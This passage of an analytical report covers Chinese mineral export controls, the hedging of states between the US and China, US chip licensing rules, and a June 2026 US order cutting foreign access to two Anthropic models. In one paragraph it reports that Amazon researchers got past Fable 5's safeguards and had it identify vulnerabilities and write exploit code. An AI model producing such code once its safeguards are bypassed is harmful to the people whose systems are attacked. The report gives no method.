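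## From July 2023: China restricts minerals in return

Beijing could threaten countermeasures in November 2026 because China refines most of the world's supply of several metals that electronics companies use in small amounts and can't easily replace. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for two of them, gallium and germanium, and it has since restricted many more.

The leverage formula also applies to China's restrictions. In a hypothetical example, a year without Chinese magnets would cost American car makers $30 billion, even after they had done their best to find other suppliers. Washington would then make concessions worth up to $30 billion, on tariffs, chip controls or anything else, to keep the magnets coming. Retaliation gives Beijing something to trade for foreign chips, or for other things it may want more, but it doesn't improve China's own chips.

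### Gallium, germanium and the heavy rare earths

Gallium is a by-product that refineries extract from the liquid used to process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Germanium comes mainly from zinc smelting and coal ash. The consultancy Project Blue estimates that China supplied 98.9% of the world's newly produced gallium in 2025 and 68.6% of its germanium, according to 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

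AI processors are mostly silicon and need little gallium or germanium, but the equipment around them needs more. Gallium compounds go into the chips that convert electricity in server power supplies and into the lasers that send data through optical fibres. Manufacturers add germanium to the glass core of those fibres and use it in some high-speed communications chips.

The rare earths are 17 metals that occur together and are hard to separate. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). For the heavier ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, its share of refining was close to 99% in 2023, though much of the ore came from Myanmar. These two metals keep magnets strong when they get hot. Such magnets drive motors in cars, missiles and the machines that move silicon wafers around a chip factory.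 Yttrium, which the industry classes with the heavy rare earths, protects the inside of etching machines from the gases they use. Erbium amplifies light signals in long fibre links between data centres.

Existing AI data centres would therefore keep running through a Chinese cutoff, but new ones would become slower and more expensive to build once companies had used up their stocks. The cutoff would disrupt car factories much sooner, because they often hold only a few weeks' supply of magnets.

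### From licences to a ban

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its new rules on chipmaking machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. The requirement began on 1 August and covered all destinations. Recorded exports of both metals fell to zero that month before partly recovering. China extended the requirement to graphite in December 2023 and to antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024.

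A licence system lets Chinese officials slow shipments without formally refusing them. They also learn who needs the metal and what for, since applicants have to name the final user. This is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described in banking.

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and blacklisted about 140 more companies. China's ban followed the next day, according to Space Daily's *China produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium* (2026). One clause in principle barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and required stricter checks on graphite shipments, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Another barred exports of any dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to American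 military users.

The ban was evaded, much as the American chip controls were. Reuters found that between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, neither of which mines much antimony. That was more than in almost the whole of the previous three years.

### The rare-earth controls of 2025

China next restricted minerals in response to tariffs rather than chip controls. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. In May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

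In late September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, including erbium, and on some battery materials and processing equipment. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths or magnets made up as little as 0.1% of their value. For a $200 million chipmaking machine, that threshold would be $200,000. China said it would decide case by case whether to allow supplies for making advanced chips and the tools that produce them.

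This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It would have been difficult to enforce, because few manufacturers know where the metal in every small motor came from, but a company that depended on Chinese magnets could hardly have ignored it. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Both measures were still pending when he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

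### The truce and its extension

The two leaders agreed to a truce in Busan. The United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and suspended the Affiliates Rule and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year. China suspended its October controls and its own port fees for a year, and promised to buy American soybeans. Soon afterwards it also suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

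China kept its licence requirements for mineral exports but gave some exporters longer-lasting licences. The White House had announced that China would in effect remove all the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023.

| Measure | Imposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
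| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for the American military | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Most of the suspensions were due to end around 10 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the October controls by two months while negotiators worked on a lasting trade deal (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Both governments also extended their suspensions of several shipping measures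 (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

A week later the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban by two months, although it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire on 27 November. The ban on sales to the American military stayed in place, as reported in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

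The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several reasons for this restraint. Xi faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington until then. A researcher at China's commerce ministry said Beijing was waiting to see what the United States would decide. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch".

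Beijing also seems to doubt that the rule reflects Trump's own wishes. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Chinese officials attribute the new curbs partly to divisions within the administration. That view gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump.

The extension is short, so the suspended restrictions could soon return. Both mineral suspensions end before the chip rule's February deadline for existing data centres, so Beijing will have to decide whether to renew them before it knows the rule's full effect.

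### Whether minerals bought concessions on chips

The Straits Times says China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. This is convincing for tariffs, because American car makers were running out of magnets while the two sides negotiated. The evidence that the controls also led Washington to loosen its restrictions on chips is weaker.

China's early metal controls won no visible concessions. The United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, a few months after China introduced the gallium licences, and issued the AI Diffusion Rule about six weeks after the December 2024 ban. American policy began to ease only after China restricted magnets, because a shortage of them could stop a car factory within weeks.

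The United States twice eased export restrictions as a direct result of bargaining over rare earths. In late May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, complaining that Beijing was approving magnet exports too slowly. It lifted the restriction in early July, after talks in London had produced a deal on magnets. The link is equally clear for the Affiliates Rule, whose suspension began with the truce and now expires on the same day as China's suspension of its October controls. Both restrictions were only weeks old when they were eased, though, and the older controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place.

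The decision to allow H20 sales is harder to explain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had included it in the magnet deal, and it came in July 2025, five weeks after the London talks. But Lutnick had a reason to emphasise the bargain, because a concession to China looks better if the United States got something for it. Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied for the decision and met Trump only days before it. The April restriction had come in the middle of the tariff fight, and the administration may have intended to trade it away.

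Beijing then resisted the sales. Chinese officials had apparently wanted relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory instead, according to an August 2025 report in the Financial Times. That relief would have helped Huawei much more, but Washington did not grant it.

Minerals explain the H200 decision of December 2025 even less well. The decision came almost six weeks after the truce, whose published terms did not cover advanced chips. Nvidia's lobbying, the 25% tariff and the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent would explain it on their own. The truce may still have helped by making a friendly gesture to Beijing easier to defend.

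The November 2026 rule is the best evidence that China's mineral controls give it limited leverage, since Washington issued the rule while China could have restored the controls within days. Domestic politics is again a simpler explanation for the timing. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which relays a CNN report, describes both a split within the administration over chip sales and public scrutiny of the Commerce Department after the scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

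Beijing has asked Europe for something more specific. In October 2026 it offered to keep easing rare-earth licences and said it hoped Europe would help resolve particular cases in which Chinese buyers needed licences for dual-use goods, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Europe's response should be a clearer test of this leverage than the American record, where tariffs, soybeans and aircraft were part of the same negotiation.

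### How fast buyers can find other suppliers

Buyers of Chinese metals can substitute too, and high prices give them a reason to. 观察者网 reported that by September 2026, gallium and germanium prices outside China had risen to nine to ten times their level when the controls began. Prices stayed high even though China had suspended its ban on sales to the United States ten months earlier. The worldwide licence requirement was still in force, and demand from AI and fibre networks was growing.

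S&P Global's forecasts, cited in the same article, allow a rough comparison of supply and demand outside China. The 2030 supply figures assume that companies complete their announced projects.

| Tonnes a year outside China | Gallium, 2026 | Gallium, 2030 | Germanium, 2026 | Germanium, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 20 | 386 | 31 | 126 |
| Demand implied by the forecasts | 698 | about 1,100 | 208 | about 260 |
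| Shortfall | 678 | about 720 | 177 | about 135 |
| Share of demand covered | 3% | 35% | 15% | 48% |

The share of gallium that the rest of the world makes for itself would rise more than tenfold in four years. But demand is growing so quickly that other countries would still need slightly more Chinese gallium in 2030 than they do now. Their need for Chinese germanium would fall by about a quarter. Project Blue's founder, Jack Bedder, thinks buyers could greatly reduce their dependence on China within five years, but that ending it altogether is much less realistic.

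Investors also have to worry that high prices won't last. Gallium cost roughly $300 a kilogram in mid-2023. At that price, a refinery recovering 50 tonnes a year would earn about $15 million from it, compared with $135 million or more at nine times the price. If China lifted its controls, most of that income could disappear just as a new plant opened. Beijing can therefore discourage competitors by relaxing its restrictions, as well as by producing large amounts of cheap metal.

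Governments have acted to reduce this risk. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, the owner of the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The United States and Australia committed more than $3.5 billion to critical-mineral projects in April 2026, nearly double their original plan. Pax Silica's members have also made minerals part of their joint work. Private companies are investing too, and the American miner Energy Fuels is buying the German magnet maker VAC for $1.9 billion (Evelyn, 2026, *Energy Fuels acquires German magnet maker VAC for $1.9 bln*).

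Japan has been trying the longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Tokyo then financed the Australian company Lynas as an alternative supplier. Over the next decade or so, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, but it still depended almost wholly on China for heavy rare earths. Lynas first produced separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth, only in May 2025, at its plant in Malaysia. In 2026 Japan went four months without Chinese gallium before shipments resumed, according to *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026). Tokyo is now working with Washington on a wider supply chain, but geopolitical disputes have slowed them, according to *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026).

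China is trying to slow its new competitors directly. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for separating rare earths, much as the club withholds the tools for making chips. On 22 June 2026 it put export controls on ten American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, after Washington expanded a list of Chinese companies it links to the military. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the move as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports, but predicts that it will raise costs for American rare-earth projects and delay them.

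## From January 2025: states that deal with both sides

Few states have anything like China's minerals to retaliate with, and most trade heavily with both China and the United States and want to keep both relationships. On 6 January 2025, for example, Indonesia became a full member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. A week later the Biden administration put Indonesia in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped its imports of American chips. Indonesia has since signed a trade agreement with Washington and joined a Chinese-led AI organisation, and in July 2026 it was still discussing membership of Pax Silica.

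### What hedging involves and what it costs

The most obvious way to hedge is to buy chips from both suppliers. But Nvidia's and Huawei's chips need different software, so a small country would have to pay for two sets of engineers. Huawei also has few chips to spare, and in 2025 it was reportedly offering customers in the Gulf and South-east Asia only a few thousand. On 13 May 2025 BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the announcement within about a day.

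Hosting data centres for both sides earns a country more than hosting them for only one. It can host Microsoft and a company serving ByteDance, for example, and collect taxes from both. But American officials may come to see the whole country as a smuggling route.

A government can also sign a bilateral deal with Washington instead of joining its coalition. It may get lower tariffs and new investment without publicly taking sides. But it has to bargain alone, and its promises are binding, unlike those in the Pax Silica Declaration.

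Joining two rival groupings is the easiest move at first, because signing commits a state to very little. The state loses out later if one side insists that it choose or stops sharing anything sensitive with it.

A simple calculation shows when hedging makes sense. Suppose access to American chips is worth V to a state, and its dealings with China are worth C. If it hedges, it keeps C but has a probability h of losing the chips. If it aligns fully with the United States, it gives up C and still has some probability, a, of losing the chips. Hedging is the better choice if

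C > (h − a) × V.

With invented values of V = 30 and C = 3, a state gains from hedging as long as it raises the risk of a cutoff by less than 10 percentage points. Punishing hedgers raises their risk of a cutoff (h), but this deters hedging only if the club also keeps the risk for aligned states (a) low by supplying them reliably.

### The Gulf states trade Chinese ties for chips

The United Arab Emirates made the clearest break with Chinese suppliers, though mostly through one company. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, used to work closely with Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for most of the Middle East. That December, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. By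 February 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security assurances that the US and Emirati governments supported.

These concessions gave Washington exclusivity with G42, whose compliance it could check, but not with the UAE as a whole. Another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese investments. Emirati phone companies kept their Huawei equipment, and the UAE stayed in BRICS, which it had joined in January 2024. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment still described the UAE as a traditional American ally that was increasingly working with China on AI.

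The UAE got a lot in return. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If all 500,000 were B200s, they would equal about 1.25 million H100s, well above Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. It had already announced plans to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years.

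Approvals came more slowly than the announcement implied. In October 2025 Washington licensed some exports to American companies operating in the UAE, and in November it authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Each GB300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the total is nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, well above the Diffusion Rule's cap on ordinary imports for the whole country. Three months later G42 offered continuous monitoring of its chips, and in July 2026 news reports described a further easing for the UAE.

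Saudi Arabia got the same authorisation in November 2025, for up to 35,000 chips, but had done less to loosen its ties to China. The buyer was Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had set up that May. Humain's chief executive has said the company will not buy from Huawei. But Huawei has run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023, and the state oil company Aramco has installed DeepSeek's model in one of its data centres. The kingdom had not joined Pax Silica by late 2026. BRICS invited it to join in 2023, and the government has avoided saying clearly whether it accepted.

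The UAE probably conceded more than Saudi Arabia because the two countries were bargaining with different administrations. G42 made its main concessions to the Biden administration, which cared most about China. Humain got its chips from the Trump administration during a visit in which the Saudi crown prince raised a promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The concession needed for access evidently depends on who is in the White House, which gives buyers a reason to stay on good terms with China, the other supplier.

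Both cases support Drezner's prediction that friendly states concede more than adversaries. Beijing turned down chips that Washington offered, while Abu Dhabi reorganised its leading technology company to get them. The Gulf states also lacked a good alternative to American chips. They had plenty of money and energy, but Huawei could not have sold them nearly as many chips.

### Indonesia and Malaysia prefer bilateral deals

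Most of South-east Asia has been warier of Pax Silica. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues that the region's governments see it as an American bid for influence against China, with few enforceable economic terms. Bilateral deals offer much of the same investment and market access without public alignment. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. All three include provisions on critical minerals.

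Under its agreement, Indonesia promised not to impose discriminatory digital services taxes on American companies and to make cross-border data flows easier, according to the state news agency ANTARA (2026). It made these lasting promises in exchange for relief from the US emergency tariffs that had led it to negotiate. The two governments signed on 19 February. The next day the US Supreme Court struck down those tariffs as unlawful, although Washington soon imposed others under a different law.

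On 16 July 2026, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. He told reporters the next day that Indonesia was still involved in Pax Silica and that the two schemes were "not necessarily at odds", ANTARA reported. He said WAICO treats AI as a tool, while Pax Silica covers broader digital development. This description plays down the rivalry between the two groupings' leaders, but Pax Silica is mainly about who makes and supplies the technology, so a state could take part in it while discussing AI governance in Shanghai.

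Malaysia's hedge rests more on business than on diplomacy. Its data centres in Johor serve American and Chinese customers, and the Chinese customers have made it a major supplier of computing power that China can't otherwise buy. The government has also tried to reassure Washington. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. In its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, it accepted that if Washington imposes future trade restrictions on security grounds, Malaysia will adopt measures with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. Some Malaysian politicians complained that this clause gave up the country's independence in trade policy.

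These countries might get better terms by negotiating together. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN members could use their new Digital Economy Framework Agreement as a common basis for bargaining. They could ask for mineral processing plants instead of just mining, for technology transfer, and for notice before Washington restricts access to frontier models. She thinks this is unlikely. Critical minerals are concentrated in Indonesia and the Philippines, so those two countries have the most to gain from separate deals. Several members had also made their own deals before the regional agreement was ready for signature.

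### India joins the club but stays in BRICS

India was absent when Pax Silica began in December 2025, and opposition politicians at home treated this as a humiliation. It joined ten weeks later. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that the partnership, unlike the Diffusion Rule, had no licensing requirements. India therefore regained easy access to chips without giving up much. Its main contributions are chip designers and mineral processing, according to Simanjuntak, along with the political weight of a large country that has its own rivalry with China.

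India was chairing BRICS, whose members include China, Russia and Iran, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. But it has stayed out of WAICO, presumably because it does not want to strengthen an organisation that China initiated and hosts.

India hedges less on hardware than on diplomacy. It banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020 and has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. Its public computing scheme runs mostly on American chips. China has mainly contributed open-weight models, which don't create the same dependence. In January 2025 India's technology minister announced plans to host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, where Beijing can't switch it off. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American analysts still worry about India's growing reliance on Chinese technology. American suppliers will also have to compete with Indian ones.

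India could keep this mixture of memberships because Washington wanted it in the coalition as a counterweight to China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008 partly for the same reason. A smaller country with the same memberships would have less to offer.

### Singapore and the Philippines join for different reasons

Singapore and the Philippines were the only South-east Asian states to have signed the Pax Silica Declaration by mid-2026. Their reasons seem very different, judging by figures Simanjuntak reports from the 2026 survey by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore. Respondents from government, business, universities and the media said which power their country should align with if it had to choose, and 76.8% of those in the Philippines picked the United States over China. The Philippines was also the only ASEAN country where a majority, 55%, expected relations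 with China to worsen over the next three years.

In Singapore, 66.3% picked China, up from 47.1% a year earlier. A government that followed elite opinion would probably not have helped found an American-led group. Simanjuntak sees Singapore's membership as a hedge. The country trades heavily with China but lets American forces use its air and naval bases, and a non-binding declaration supports the security relationship without committing Singapore to much. The survey can't show that the government reasoned this way, and the respondents aren't a sample of the population. But opinion shifted sharply in one year, which she attributes partly to American tariffs, and this suggests that Singapore doesn't base its policy on sentiment.

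The Philippines got something more tangible, a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. But the project shows why neighbouring governments might hesitate. In May 2026 the Philippine official in charge of the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity. Farmers' groups and left-wing parties have protested against the zone, and there were more protests in November around the ASEAN summit.

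### Which states have signed both agreements

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining both sides. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), it became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement less than three weeks later. Radio Azattyk's *Pax Silica или WAICO* calls it the only country in both groupings and reports that it is being asked to choose between them. Kazakhstan has a practical reason to stay on good terms with Washington. In November 2025 it announced plans to buy up to $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, for which it needs American licences.

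The known lists of signatories support this claim. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) accounts for 28 of WAICO's 29 first signatories, listing Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Pax Silica has no African members, so any overlap must be among the Asian states or the one remaining country. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of these eight states belongs to Pax Silica.

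Some lists also count Singapore as a WAICO member, but Fudan University doesn't name it, and neither does *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the founding ceremony. The ministry's account names only five of the foreign signatories (Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia), so it doesn't settle whether Malaysia signed. In the table, "not named" means that a state may have signed but these accounts don't name it.

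| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | BRICS | US licence needed for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Signed | Member | Yes, from November 2026 |
| India | Member | No | Member | No |
| Indonesia | In talks (July 2026) | Signed | Member | Yes, from November 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Member | Signed | Partner | Yes, from 2023 |
| Malaysia | No | Not named | Partner | Yes, from November 2026 |
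| Philippines | Member | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Not named | Invited, status unclear | Yes, from 2023 |
| Singapore | Founder | No | No | Yes, from November 2026 |
| Thailand | No | Not named | Partner | Yes, from November 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Member | No | Member | Yes, from 2023; eased in July 2026 |

The last column describes the general position for each destination, but a sale to a Chinese-owned company in any of these countries needs a licence. The earlier date applies to three groups of countries where sales have needed licences since October 2023. The November 2026 rule restored that requirement when it removed the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

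### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule that restricted remote access to chips also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the destinations that need licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's only stated reason was that the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement covers sales within each country as well as imports, so a Malaysian company can't avoid it by buying chips from another company in Malaysia.

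The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Any government thinking of hosting Chinese customers now has to consider that it might be added.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences if the exporter reports the transactions. Amazon can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. If approvals take months, customers will probably move to the American company. The exemption doesn't cover the separate rule on remote access, so Oracle may still need a licence for the chips it runs for ByteDance in Johor.

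The five countries may also find it harder to design their own chips. Factories such as TSMC's must treat an advanced processor as a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer or the packaging company can show otherwise. The new rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show this. That is awkward for Malaysia, which agreed in March 2025 to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years so that Malaysian companies could design their own chips.

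None of the governments whose first reactions are clear threatened to retaliate. Singapore's response was the most carefully worded. Its ministries said they were discussing the rule with American officials, including how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore was in effect asking for an exemption like the one American companies have. The ministries also stressed the rule of law and said they do not condone companies using a link with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

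Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said her government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she told CNBC (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

Indonesia and Malaysia had already been helping American investigators or making their own inquiries. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks missing their processors, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. Ang notes that Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.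 Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, that it was checking whether companies had re-exported imported chips.

The Brazilian government's position has been less clear, as has the reason for putting Brazil on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that BIS never explained the decision and that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to Ceará, where ByteDance is to use a large new data centre, and argues that the rule targets the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

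A Brazilian company that buys chips to rent to ByteDance will need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS listed no exemption for recommender systems from the five-country requirement. BIS did exempt them from the rule on remote access, and ByteDance could perhaps have argued under that rule that a data centre for TikTok mainly runs such systems. That may be why BIS wanted Brazil on the list, though it hasn't said so.

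The effects in Brazil could go well beyond ByteDance. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, mentions private data centres that the federal government is encouraging through a tax scheme called Redata, and the government's own plan to buy a supercomputer.

### Whether the rule punishes hedging

At first sight the list looks like a punishment for hedging, because four of the five countries on it are outside Pax Silica and are members or partners of BRICS. Brazil and Indonesia had also signed the WAICO agreement four months earlier.

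Other cases don't fit this pattern. Singapore was on the list even though it helped found Pax Silica and has no formal tie to BRICS, while India stayed off it while chairing BRICS. Malaysia and Indonesia were listed even though both had signed trade agreements with the United States.

The movement of chips explains the list better than diplomacy does. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and has a subsidiary in Indonesia, and Malaysia hosts some of the largest known clusters serving Chinese companies. American prosecutors had described a smuggling route through Malaysia and Thailand in 2025. Brazil differs because its project is meant to supply a Chinese company openly, but it too concerns Chinese use of American chips rather than Brazil's membership of any group.

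Friendly relations with the United States may still have made a difference. Tencent rents a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Japan, but BIS didn't add Japan to its list of risky destinations. One reason could be that Japan enforces its own export controls and there's less suspicion that chips disappear there. Another is that Washington needs Japan's cooperation on chipmaking equipment. Singapore is close to the United States too, but it controls no comparable chokepoint.

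The rule penalises hedging by hosting data centres for Chinese customers, but largely ignores diplomatic hedging. It also applies to companies that have never dealt with China, because of where they are located. For example, a Singaporean hospital group that wants its own computing cluster now has to apply for a licence.

This weakens the case for aligning with Washington. In the calculation above, a state should stop hedging if doing so makes its supply of chips much safer. Singapore's experience suggests that Pax Silica membership offers little such protection, so a is larger and the gap between h and a is smaller. An Indonesian minister deciding whether to sign the Declaration can see that Singapore, the only founding member in the region, got the same restrictions as Indonesia. Signing would still bring investment and some goodwill, but apparently not a secure supply of chips.

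Washington could change that calculation by how it grants licences. If it approves Singapore's applications quickly, or agrees to the "trusted access" that Singapore wants, while Indonesia's applications wait, membership will finally bring a definite benefit. It could also require specific anti-smuggling measures from all five governments in return for licences. The promises from Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur suggest this would work, at least with countries that have an industry that depends on chips they can't get elsewhere.

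## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two AI models

Most of the concessions states made to stay in Washington's favour were aimed at getting chips. In June 2026 the United States also cut off foreign access to two finished AI models and exempted no ally.

On 9 June Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude, released its newest model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing.

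At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

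The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. In early July, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the United States was still withholding it from India.

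### The disputed reasons for the order

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, the order did not stop hackers from getting the same help from other models.

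The government says it made its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, because no review was required.

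Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others said Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Punishment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

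The legal basis is also in doubt, because BIS had long held that remote computing was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but covered foreigners of every nationality. Commerce could argue that access amounts to export because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak, since BIS has said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

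### Why allies lost more than China

A chip embargo leaves buyers with the chips they already have, but customers of a hosted model keep nothing when access is cut off. On 12 June, foreign customers lost access to Fable within hours, and any software that relied on it had to switch to another model or stop working.

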